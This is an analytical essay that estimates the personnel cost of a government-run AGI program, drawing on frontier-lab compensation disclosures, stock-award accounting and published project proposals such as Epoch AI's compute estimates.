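# What it would cost to staff a government AGI program at frontier-lab pay

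## Government AGI programs and what their cost estimates leave out

A public AGI program is a project that a state funds and directs to build artificial intelligence at or beyond the level of the leading companies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of intellectual work. Today, companies known as frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that by February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, was also calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

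As of December 2026, no state publicly runs an AGI program, and governments rely on private labs for the most capable models. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) describes the US Genesis Mission as an Energy Department effort to double scientific productivity within a decade. The mission applies AI to science and uses tools and computing credits from the private labs. Europe's plans come closer to a government AGI program. On December 2, seven states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which will pool public computing capacity and private investment in a new laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). EFAI should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

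A government AGI program has to buy compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power used to build and run AI models, and hire people. Personnel cost is everything an employer spends on staff, including salary, bonuses, benefits, payroll tax and stock. Stock-based compensation, which is pay in shares or options, is an important part of pay at frontier labs. A company records it as an expense although no cash leaves the company. A government has no shares to give, so it would have to match that part of the package in some other way.

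The published plans for a public AGI program have plenty to offer on compute. On personnel cost they have almost nothing.

### Who would employ the researchers

The best-known scenario comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

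Aschenbrenner does not think those researchers need to become state employees, though he allows that they might. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the cloud companies, the labs and the government. The researchers would then presumably stay on a company payroll, with the government paying the company. He mentions their pay only in a joke about the "ridiculously-overcomped" lifestyle they would be leaving behind. Paying 300 researchers $10 million a year each would cost $3 billion, or 0.3% of $1 trillion, which may be why he gives no figure. But that covers only the core research team. The essay gives no headcount or salaries for the engineers, security officers, data-center operators and administrators around them.

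*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) goes much further into how a program might work. Harris and Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and data-center builders. They concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee the project. But most of the energy, defense and national security people they interviewed, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run it well from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore recommend a public-private partnership in which the labs supply the technical expertise, while the government provides high-level supervision and closely monitors security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. In a footnote, they also suggest a consortium of federally funded research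 centers, which outside contractors run. Under either arrangement, most of the researchers would not be government employees.

Harris and Harris start from the roughly $300 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI. They add an unspecified amount for security, control and governance, and conclude that a project would cost significantly more than $300 billion a year. But infrastructure spending across a whole industry is a poor guide to one project's budget, since the same data centers also serve ordinary customers. It is a worse guide to wages, because the $300 billion is capital expenditure and leaves out researchers' salaries, which are mostly an operating expense.

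Harris and Harris also doubt that the government could pay for the whole project, because $300 billion is almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. They would keep private investors involved by offering them a share of the returns from whatever the project can safely sell, and possibly tax breaks, and would reserve public money for security, control and oversight. This division would greatly affect the public wage bill, though they do not explore how. Investors would pay for the researchers who make the models more capable, while taxpayers would mainly pay for security staff, auditors and people who work on controlling AI systems. The people working on control would also be expensive to hire, since many of them work at the same labs as the capability researchers.

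*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes a stronger form of state control, in which the US government has brought all AGI development into a single project under its direct control. Even then, it is unclear who would employ the staff. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defense. Using the Act might give the government control without formally nationalizing any company, although lawyers and policy experts dispute whether this would work in practice.

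The report proposes seven safety features. None concerns pay, but several would require hiring. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board of technical experts with binding authority, an internal audit function, a separate risk-monitoring team, a division to track rival countries, and a team for each line of safety research the project pursues. A wage estimate based on an existing lab's staff list would probably leave out some of these people.

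The only structured forecast among these works comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, an account of a 2025 workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States builds one by 2035. The organizers' strict definition required the government to decide when training starts and stops and to end up with the finished model. The participants' median estimates averaged 34%, with a 90% confidence interval from 11% to 61%.

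They then split the 34% by type of project:

- a government-led consortium of laboratories, 14%
- a single private contractor, 9%
- a government laboratory, 4%
- a company that the government nationalizes partway through, 4%
- a company that the government legally compels to do the work, 3%

The workshop did not ask who would pay the staff, but people would most naturally stay with their existing employers under the consortium, the contractor and the compelled company, which together account for 26 of the 34 points. Only the government laboratory and the nationalized company, with 8 points between them, would clearly raise the prospect of researchers on a public payroll. With eleven participants and an interval that wide, the individual percentages deserve little weight. The ordering and the reason behind it seem more informative. Participants thought the government would prefer less coercive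 arrangements that let it draw on a wide range of private-sector talent, so they were already treating access to staff as a constraint on the design.

A weaker option is for the state to buy shares in the labs. President Trump told *TIME* that the United States might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Owning some of the shares would not by itself let the government direct the research, so this falls short of a public AGI program. It would also leave the labs' pay arrangements, including stock, unchanged.

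### What Epoch AI's $230 billion includes

The most careful spending figures come from the research group Epoch AI. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how much compute a US national project could assemble by the end of 2027. It assumes that the government starts the project and consolidates the private sector's AI resources, and that investment in compute reaches about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. It does not specify how far the project would rely on the private sector, so it does not address who would employ the staff.

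Berg and Ho estimated an annual budget in two ways, one of them based on past government programs. The Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4% of US GDP, which would be $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA received about 0.8% at the height of Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at the larger figure, or $732 billion in total. They assigned 80% of that, about $586 billion, to hardware and the other $146 billion to everything else. They then calculated that the hardware could perform about 1.2 × 10^29 operations in a 100-day training run, starting from the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip and assuming that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year.

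For the other estimate, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's revenue from AI hardware and multiplied it by the US share of the world's AI compute, which they assumed would stay roughly constant. This gave an average of around $230 billion a year for future hardware, on top of about $99 billion worth already in the country. Together, the existing and new hardware would equal about 27 million H100 chips, enough for around 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. The two methods give roughly similar results, which is some reassurance about the scale of the hardware but no evidence about the cost of staff.

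It is not entirely clear what the $230 billion covers. Berg and Ho describe it as the cost of hardware, but they also say the calculation assumes that hardware is about 80% of the total cost of ownership. If $230 billion is the total, hardware is $184 billion and other costs are $46 billion. If it is hardware alone, the total is about $288 billion and other costs are about $58 billion. "Total cost of ownership" normally means the cost of buying equipment and keeping it running, so these other costs would be things like electricity, cooling, buildings and maintenance. They might include pay for the technicians who replace failed chips, but not for the people who design the models.

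Berg and Ho's historical comparison also leaves out the cost of scientists. The Manhattan Project and Apollo spent their budgets on large workforces as well as machines, but Berg and Ho convert the same share of GDP into only chips and the cost of running them.

They say they are looking mainly at physical bottlenecks, so these omissions are not mistakes. They estimate that the chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and that the generating capacity might cost about $8 billion. They mention labor only among the caveats, where they note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected and needed much more human effort. The $230 billion figure is therefore better treated as a July 2025 projection of equipment costs than as the price of a national AGI project. Private companies were also already on course to spend much of that money, so the extra cost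 to taxpayers could be a good deal lower.

### Paying for staff and being able to hire them

One reason to leave wages out of these estimates is that they look too small to matter. One percent of $230 billion is $2.3 billion, which would pay a lot of people. Checking whether wages are a small part of the budget requires a headcount, an average personnel cost and a figure for compute. People who doubt that a government could build AGI often raise a separate concern about recruitment, that public pay scales would keep the program from hiring the researchers it needs. Testing that claim requires knowing what the law allows, what rival employers offer and what researchers would accept.

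A government AGI program could have enough money to match frontier-lab pay but be legally barred from offering it. Suppose a program with $230 billion a year wants to hire 1,000 researchers at $5 million each. They would cost $5 billion, or about 2% of the budget. But if they are public employees and the law caps individual pay at $500,000, the program cannot make any of these offers, however large its budget. Removing the cap would make the offers legal, but a smaller program might still be unable to afford them.

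Whether payroll is a negligible part of a program's budget depends on the program's scale. EFAI's private backers have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Spread evenly, that is €160 million a year, enough to pay 160 people €1 million each with nothing left over. The participating states are also contributing computing time, so the full budget is larger, but payroll would not be negligible at that size.

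Recruitment also depends on more than pay. A senior researcher at one leading US lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad, and many of them might struggle to get a security clearance. Harris and Harris would also prefer to put the program in new facilities far from any large city. Aschenbrenner expects constant monitoring, work inside secure rooms and less freedom to leave. These conditions would shrink the pool of candidates or raise the pay needed to attract them, quite possibly both. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best researchers would come anyway, because they see the work as a calling and would hate to be left behind. They may be right, but their judgment comes from interviews, and nobody has yet made these researchers an actual offer.

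## What frontier labs spend per employee

A wage estimate naturally starts with lab-average pay, a frontier lab's total personnel cost divided by its number of employees. Private companies rarely publish either number. Anthropic had to because it wanted to sell shares to the American public. It published a prospectus on October 26, 2026, and a week later filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added third-quarter results. OpenAI has disclosed much less, but its leaked accounts, projections it showed to investors and its British subsidiary's accounts give a rough idea of what it pays.

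### Anthropic's accounts

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and spent a little over $1.7 billion on them, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report on the amended filing. Stock-based compensation made up $1.1 billion of that. The total works out to about $322,000 per employee for the quarter, or $1.29 million over a year at the same rate. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives the average as $106,920 a month, which is the same calculation using a total of exactly $1.7 billion.

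Stock makes up about $830,000 of the annual figure. The remaining $600 million for the quarter works out to roughly $450,000 per employee per year. This second number is imprecise because it is the difference between two round figures. If the stock expense was between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion, non-stock spending could range from about $420,000 to $500,000 per employee.

The $830,000 in shares would be the harder part for a government to match, because it has no shares to offer. That was their value when Anthropic awarded them, so the shares an employee would give up by leaving may now be worth much more.

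Spending in the third quarter does not seem to have been unusual. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, which averages about $1.58 billion a quarter. Adding the third quarter gives roughly $4.86 billion for nine months. 杨 gives $4.8 billion, apparently because someone truncated the figure instead of rounding it.

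Anthropic's personnel cost in the first half of 2026 was 486% higher than a year earlier, which implies it spent about $540 million on staff in the first half of 2025. Of the $2.6 billion increase, $1.9 billion was stock and $510 million was cash pay. The other $200 million or so was presumably benefits and payroll tax.

Anthropic linked the increases in stock and cash pay to headcount growth, EconoTimes reports, but hiring cannot be the whole explanation. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Even if it had hired nobody in the first half of 2025 and already had all 5,300 people in January 2026, its headcount would have grown 5.6-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its personnel cost grew 5.9-fold. Hiring was surely more gradual, so the cost per employee must have risen, probably by a lot. If headcount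 grew steadily, the cost per employee roughly doubled, from about $0.9 million to $1.9 million a year.

A budget based on last year's pay at a frontier lab could therefore be badly out of date before a public program hired anyone.

### Which headcount to use

The $1.29 million figure comes from dividing a quarter's spending by the number of people employed on the quarter's last day. At a fast-growing company, many of those people joined partway through the quarter and drew pay for only a few weeks. Dividing by the average number of employees during the quarter would give a higher and more accurate figure.

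Anthropic's average headcount for the quarter is not public, but its growth rate allows a rough estimate. The company grew from 940 to 5,300 employees in 21 months, or about 8.6% a month. At that pace, it would have started the quarter with around 4,150 employees and averaged about 4,700. The cost per employee would then be about $1.45 million a year, some 12% above the published ratio.

The same calculation for the first half of 2026 gives an average of about 3,300 employees, which yields the $1.9 million above. A drop in cost per employee from $1.9 million to $1.45 million within a few months would be odd at a company whose value was rising. Anthropic may have done much of its hiring early in the year, in which case the average headcount for the first half was higher than 3,300 and the third-quarter figure is closer to $1.29 million. Or the first half may have included unusually large stock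 charges. A mid-year headcount would help settle this.

For Anthropic, $1.3 million per employee is a reasonable figure, but it is closer to a minimum than a midpoint. If headcount only rose during the quarter, the true average is at least that much and could easily be $1.5 million.

OpenAI's British subsidiary shows how much the choice of headcount can affect spending per employee. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that the subsidiary spent £258 million on staff that year and employed an average of 110 people, or about £2.3 million each. By April 2026, OpenAI had roughly 200 people in London. Dividing the 2025 bill by 200 would give £1.3 million, a little over half as much. Ingham's figure uses the monthly average for 2025, so it avoids the problem that affects Anthropic's ratio.

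### OpenAI's stock awards

OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025 for roughly 4,000 employees, which implies a total of about $6 billion. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) takes the average and the headcount from the *Wall Street Journal*. The average is nearly twice Anthropic's stock expense per employee.

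The OpenAI figure is weaker evidence than Anthropic's because it rests on projections for 2025 that OpenAI showed to investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, and not on audited results. Fore puts stock compensation at 46.2% of revenue, and OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Multiplying the two gives $6.04 billion, almost exactly what the per-employee figure implies. But this mostly confirms that OpenAI predicted its revenue well, and the actual stock expense could still have been higher or lower.

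The $1.5 million also leaves out salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax. Many advertised salaries at OpenAI start above $200,000, according to Fore, so the total is very likely above $1.7 million. If OpenAI spends about as much as Anthropic on everything except stock, the total is $1.95 million. If all of OpenAI spends at the same rate as its British arm, which spent about £820,000 per employee excluding stock, the total is closer to $2.6 million (at 2025's average rate of about $1.32 to the pound).

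These totals imply that OpenAI spent between $8 billion and $10 billion on staff in 2025. This is at least possible, since OpenAI's costs and expenses came to $34 billion, and Zitron found that $17.2 billion of this went to Microsoft for services, leaving $16.8 billion for staff and everything else. About $2 million per employee seems a fair working figure for OpenAI, though unlike Anthropic's figure, it depends on an assumption about cash pay.

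Press coverage often gives stock compensation as a share of revenue, which makes OpenAI look like an extreme outlier. In the comparison that The Decoder reproduces, Palantir spent 32.6% of its revenue on stock compensation in the year before it went public, Google spent 14.6%, and 18 technology companies averaged about 6%. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at $17 billion, so its $1.1 billion of stock compensation was 6.5% of revenue, close to the 18-company average.

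Anthropic's personnel cost was more than twice its revenue in 2023, as 杨 notes, and 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The share fell because revenue grew much faster than payroll, not because pay was modest. A public AGI program might have no revenue, so this share doesn't show whether a government could afford the staff. The government would have to match the amount spent per person.

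There is no comparable average for OpenAI in 2026. The Decoder reports that the company expected its compensation costs to rise by $3 billion a year through 2030. If that increase applies to stock, the stock expense would be about $9 billion in 2026. The average per employee would then stay at $1.5 million with 6,000 employees or rise to $1.8 million with 5,000. This forecast should not carry much weight because OpenAI made it before it knew how the market for researchers would develop.

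The British accounts are more reliable and show higher spending per employee. Wages and salaries came to £87.3 million in 2025, or about £794,000 per employee, and share-based compensation came to £168 million, or £1.5 million per employee. Together, they come to about $3.1 million per employee. Ingham also reports that the subsidiary received £4.7 million through a British research and development tax credit.

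It is unclear why the British average is so much higher than the estimate for the whole company. With only 110 people, a few very well-paid hires could raise it a lot, and a young office may have unusually many senior staff. Still, the British average suggests that a European program might not be able to hire cheaply, even though European salaries are usually lower. At 2025 exchange rates, the €160 million a year that private backers have committed to the European Future AI Initiative would employ fewer than 60 people at OpenAI's London average.

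### Researchers and everyone else

All these averages mix researchers with salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and office staff. A public AGI program would need some of those people, but it would mainly compete for researchers and engineers, who probably cost more than the average. It is hard to tell from the companies' accounts how much more.

Anthropic groups its expenses by what it buys. Its filing has one line for personnel and another for compute and infrastructure, which came to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The personnel line gives a total for staff alone but does not separate researchers from the sales team. OpenAI groups its expenses by purpose, such as research and development or sales and marketing, so its research spending is visible but combines staff and computing.

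OpenAI's accounts give an upper limit on its average spending per research employee. The company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, most likely for training models, according to Zitron. That left at most $8.59 billion for research staff. If half of OpenAI's 4,000 employees worked in research, they cost at most about $4.3 million each on average. The true figure must be lower, because the $8.59 billion also had to cover data, equipment and any computing from other suppliers.

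OpenAI's British accounts suggest that its non-research staff are expensive too, but they cannot establish how much more researchers earn. The accounts put the cost of research and development at £117.8 million. Even if all of that was pay, it would be only 46% of the £258 million staff bill. If half of the 110 employees were researchers, they would have cost at most £2.1 million each, while their commercial colleagues would have cost at least £2.5 million each. That seems unlikely at a company competing so hard for researchers. The office may have had many more commercial staff than researchers. If only a third did research, they could have cost up to £3.2 million each. Or the research figure may leave out some of the stock.

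Without a published split, the best that anyone can do is to see what the average allows. Suppose a fraction *s* of the employees are technical staff, meaning researchers and engineers, and each costs *k* times as much as each of the others. If the overall average is *A*, the average technical employee costs

*A* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*).

The table applies this to Anthropic, with *A* set at $1.3 million.

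| Cost of a technical employee relative to others | 40% of staff are technical | 50% | 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | $1.3 million | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Twice as much | $1.9 million | $1.7 million | $1.6 million |
| Three times as much | $2.2 million | $2.0 million | $1.8 million |
| Everyone else works for nothing | $3.3 million | $2.6 million | $2.2 million |

The bottom row sets an upper limit, though no real company would fit it. If the overall average is $1.3 million per employee and half of Anthropic's staff are technical, technical staff cannot cost more than $2.6 million each on average. A more believable range is $1.6 million to $2.2 million. Using an overall average of $1.45 million, to allow for hiring during the quarter, raises all of these figures by about 12%.

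OpenAI spends an average of $2 million per employee, and half its staff are in technical jobs. The same calculation gives $2.7 million per technical employee if they cost twice as much as other staff, and $3 million if they cost three times as much. A research staff of 2,000 would then cost between $5.3 billion and $6 billion, leaving $2.6 billion or more under the $8.59 billion ceiling for other research expenses. Both ratios are therefore consistent with OpenAI's accounts, though the accounts don't prove that either is right.

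Fore reports that Tim Tully, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, told *Fortune* in 2025 that research scientists at a well-funded startup can receive stock grants of $2 million to $4 million. Companies usually spread such grants over about four years, so this would be $500,000 to $1 million a year. Anthropic's average stock expense across all its staff, $830,000, is already in the upper half of that range. Tully was describing startups in general, and the leading labs probably grant more now.

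Even an average for researchers alone would not show what a typical researcher earns, because a few very large packages can raise it. One employee with a package worth $100 million a year would add about $19,000 to Anthropic's average across 5,300 people. Ten such packages would add about $190,000, or about 15%. A median would be more useful for estimating the pay needed to hire an ordinary member of a research team, but neither company has published one. The median is probably below the average, perhaps well below.

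Anthropic argues in its filing that talent density matters more than headcount, 杨 reports, and it has kept its workforce small compared with Meta's 67,000. Its average spending per employee reflects this selective hiring. A public program that could not be as selective might pay less per person but get less from each employee, or it might need more people to do the same work.

The amount a government should budget per employee therefore depends on whom it plans to hire. Rebuilding a whole lab, including its lawyers and recruiters, would cost about $1.3 million per employee at Anthropic's rates and $2 million at OpenAI's. A program made up mostly of researchers and engineers would probably cost more per employee. If the government hired 1,000 researchers and budgeted for them at Anthropic's overall average, it would probably run out of money with a quarter to a third of the year left. Budgeting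 $2 million for every guard and accountant would leave a large surplus.

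## Replacing company stock with public money

A government replacing company stock with cash could not set the amount from the stock expense in a lab's accounts alone, because that expense is based on the shares' value on the day of the award. An employee weighing an outside offer cares more about what the shares are worth now and what they might be worth later.

### How companies pay in stock

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee one share on a later date, when it "vests", if the employee still works at the company. Suppose a company's shares are worth $10 and it grants an engineer 200,000 RSUs, a quarter of which vest each year for four years. The grant-date value is $2 million, and the company records it as an expense of $500,000 a year. If the engineer leaves after two years, they keep 100,000 shares and lose the rest.

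If the share price rises to $100 soon after the grant and stays there, the engineer receives shares worth $5 million a year, or $20 million in all, while the company still records an expense of $500,000 a year. The company never records the extra $18 million as an expense, though it does record some payroll tax on the higher value.

The other shareholders bear that cost. The company could have sold the 200,000 shares to investors for $20 million, but it gave them to the engineer for work it recorded at $2 million. If 100 million shares existed before, everyone else's stake shrinks by about 0.2%. If the price instead falls to $1 a share, the company still records $2 million, although the engineer ends up with only $200,000.

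Stock options give an employee the right to buy shares at a fixed exercise price, usually the share's value on the day of the grant. The company estimates the option's value on that day with a pricing formula and records that amount. An option to buy one share at $10 yields a $90 gain if the employee exercises it when the share is worth $100, and it expires worthless if the share stays below $10.

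Some effects of a rising share price do reach the income statement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 but a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the company had to revalue notes it had issued to investors because its stock had gone up. The same rise made employees' awards more valuable, but the company recorded no matching charge.

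Anthropic also matches employees' charitable donations. Rijo reports a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for the program in the third quarter. The company spent $1.7 billion on personnel that quarter, so the personnel figure cannot include the charge. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes the program as a cost to shareholders. A researcher who plans to give away a lot of money might want a government to offer the same benefit.

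### The gap at Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Its employee awards then covered about 2.8 billion shares, 1.77 billion under options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That is about two and a half times the 1.127 billion shares sold in the offering (Anthropic, 2026). At the offering price, the employee shares were worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per employee. Exercising the options would cost employees about $5.2 billion, which lowers the average to $42.9 million before tax.

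At the third quarter's rate of $1.1 billion a quarter, Anthropic would take 53 years to record $232.5 billion as stock expense. The comparison is a little unfair, since the awards built up over several years and the company has not yet expensed all of them. The exercise prices give a better sense of how little of the awards' value will ever appear in the accounts.

The options' average exercise price is $2.91. If Anthropic set each exercise price at the share's value on the grant date, as US companies normally do for tax reasons, the shares under option were worth about $5.2 billion when it granted the options. An option cannot be worth more than the share it buys, so the total expense for these options, past and future, should be no more than $5.2 billion. The expense could be somewhat higher if Anthropic later decided that its shares had been worth more on those dates than it first thought,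 as companies often do before a listing. At the IPO price, the options were worth $142 billion after subtracting the cost of exercising them.

The pay of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, shows the same gap on a smaller scale. In *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, Gerut (2026) reports that the filing values their 2025 stock and options at about $13 million combined, and calculates that the awards would be worth about $330 million if the company were worth $2 trillion. At the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, they would be worth roughly $250 million, about 19 times the recorded value.

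The recorded expense may also be incomplete. Gerut reports that the Amodeis' RSUs start paying out only once Anthropic goes public. Under US accounting rules, a company normally records no expense for an award that depends on a listing until the listing happens, then immediately records the full expense for work already done. If ordinary employees' RSUs carry the same condition, the third-quarter figure leaves them out, and $1.3 million is too low an estimate of Anthropic's annual cost per employee. The fourth-quarter accounts should show whether this is the case.

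A typical employee probably holds much less than the $43.9 million average. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million. If 2,800 of the 5,300 employees are above $10 million, the median is probably not far above $10 million, or about a quarter of the average. These estimates are model-based and differ between sources. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) gives CNBC's figure of at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more.

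### What a government would have to pay

The cheapest approach is to pay the grant-date value of the stock in cash. At the rates in the labs' accounts, that would cost about $830,000 a year per employee to match Anthropic and $1.5 million to match OpenAI, or $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion a year for 1,000 people. This is a fair comparison for new hires because a lab would grant them shares at today's price, making the grant-date value equal to the market value of the offer. However, the government should use the size of new grants rather than the recorded expense, which includes older grants.

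If the share price is about right, it already includes the growth that investors expect, so a recruit who is paid the shares' current value doesn't need to be paid for the expected gain as well. Suppose investors expect a 10% return each year, which compensates them for the risk that the shares do badly. Shares worth $2 million today would then be worth $2.93 million on average after four years. A government that promised $2.93 million in cash after four years would be paying the recruit for a risk the recruit no longer bears. At 4% interest, the promise would cost about $2.5 million today, $500,000 more than the shares.

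Past gains are a poor guide to what a new stock grant is worth. For Anthropic's shares to rise tenfold from the IPO price, the company would have to be worth about $15 trillion, nearly three times as much as Apple, which Fore puts at $5.12 trillion. Some AI researchers may think this quite likely, and a government may have to pay more to hire them even if it disagrees.

Buying out unvested stock would cost far more. The 1.03 billion RSUs still depended on employees continuing to work at Anthropic, so anyone who left would lose theirs. At the IPO price of $83 a share, they were worth $85.2 billion, or $16.1 million per employee. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the average was $18.8 million. Some of the options are probably unvested too, but the prospectus figures that EconoTimes reports do not separate vested from unvested options. If all the options were unvested, the average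 at the IPO price would rise to $42.9 million.

For 1,000 average employees, the buyout would therefore cost at least $16 billion, or $4 billion a year if the government spread it over four years. Adding the full annual stock expense would be double-counting, because the shares an employee would have received over those four years are largely the same shares the company is now expensing. If the government replaces them at their current value, it needs to add only the new grants the lab would have made during that time.

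The size of the buyout would depend largely on when each person joined. Anthropic employees hired in 2023 hold nine figures' worth of stock, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO*. If one of them received a single four-year grant that is now worth $100 million, about a quarter would still be unvested, and replacing that quarter would cost about $25 million. Replacing the stock of someone who joined in June 2026 would cost much less. Anthropic raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and a $4 million grant at that price would have been worth about $6 million at the IPO, nearly all of it unvested. A program on a limited budget might be better off recruiting recent hires.

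The government also has to decide how to pay recruits for the stock they give up. A recruit could take a lump sum on the first day and leave, so paying on the original vesting dates would make more sense. The government could fix the dollar amount in advance, which would make the bill predictable, but the recruit would miss any further gain in the shares. Or it could pay whatever the shares are worth on each date and take on the price risk. Either way, the lab could respond with a new stock grant without spending cash.

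The government would not have to replace researchers' stock if it hired their companies, as Harris and Harris recommend, because the researchers would stay at those companies and their shares would keep vesting. It would still have to consider its project's effect on the share price, since researchers might leave if the work made their own stock worthless.

### Why cash can be worth more than shares

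An employee with most of their wealth in one company's stock cannot spread the risk as an investor with many holdings can, and usually cannot sell unvested shares. *The Efficiency of Equity-Linked Compensation* (2001) points out that undiversified managers bear all of a company's risk, but the market rewards them only for the part that diversified investors cannot avoid, so they value the stock at less than its market price.

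Hall and Murphy, in *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives*, use this to explain why executives demand large premiums to take options in place of cash. They find that the usual pricing formula, Black-Scholes, overstates what options are worth to the people who receive them. The argument applies well beyond executives. In *The Trouble with Stock Options*, Hall and Murphy report that by 2002, more than 90% of the options that large US companies granted went to managers and employees below the chief executive. They argue that options often cost a company more than its workers think they are worth.

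A simple example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a grant of shares worth $2 million today will end up worth either $0.4 million or $3.6 million, with equal probability, and ignore interest. A researcher has other wealth *w*, in millions of dollars, and judges each outcome by −1 ÷ (total wealth), a standard formula for someone fairly averse to risk. The certain cash payment *c* that the researcher would find just as good as the shares satisfies

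1 ÷ (*w* + *c*) = ½ × 1 ÷ (*w* + 0.4) + ½ × 1 ÷ (*w* + 3.6).

If the researcher has $1 million of other wealth, *c* is $1.15 million, so they would be just as happy with that much cash as with the $2 million in shares the company gives up. The table also shows the results for a wealthier researcher, and for a more optimistic one who thinks the good outcome is $7.6 million, for an average of $4 million.

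| What the researcher expects the shares to be worth on average | Cash equivalent with $1 million of other wealth | Cash equivalent with $10 million of other wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | $1.15 million | $1.79 million |
| $4 million | $1.41 million | $3.07 million |

A government could probably hire a cautious researcher with little savings for less than the face value of the stock. To hire one who has $10 million and is optimistic about AI companies, it would have to pay about 50% more than face value. Many of the people the government most wants are likely to be rich and optimistic.

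A listing also weakens the case for cash, because employees who can sell their shares as they vest bear the price risk only until vesting. Anthropic's employees cannot yet sell that freely. Non-founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. The company seems to want staff who can live with the risk, since it asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, Fore notes.

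Public money carries risk too, because a legislature can cancel a program or refuse to fund the next payment. A researcher who gives up shares for four years of promised cash would reasonably want the money held in a trust fund, where a later government could not easily take it back.

### Bonuses, notional shares and prizes

Deferred cash is the simplest substitute for stock. A program might promise a researcher $2 million in four annual payments of $500,000, as long as they still work there when each payment is due. At 4% interest, the government could cover this by setting aside about $1.8 million today. The government knows the maximum cost in advance, and the researcher bears little risk if the money is in a trust. The payments reward people for staying but not for working harder or faster.

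Paying staff in deferred cash instead of stock could be an advantage. Lab employees who own stock bear part of the cost when safety work delays a product. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's safeguards against model theft delayed frontier training by more than a month, and that its prospectus warns investors that safety measures may slow its progress and affect its revenue. Staff on deferred cash would lose nothing from such a delay if the program lasted long enough to pay them.

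Some recruits would still want a chance at a large gain. The government could give them notional shares, which are promises of cash that rise and fall in value with an index of AI companies. If 1,000 researchers each received $2 million of these and the index rose tenfold, the government's commitment would grow from $2 billion to $20 billion, and taxpayers would bear the whole increase. The government could avoid most of this risk by buying $2 billion of the shares in the index at the start. If it took stakes in the labs, as Trump has suggested, it could use those instead. It could also cap the payout at three times the original value, which would limit the bill to $6 billion.

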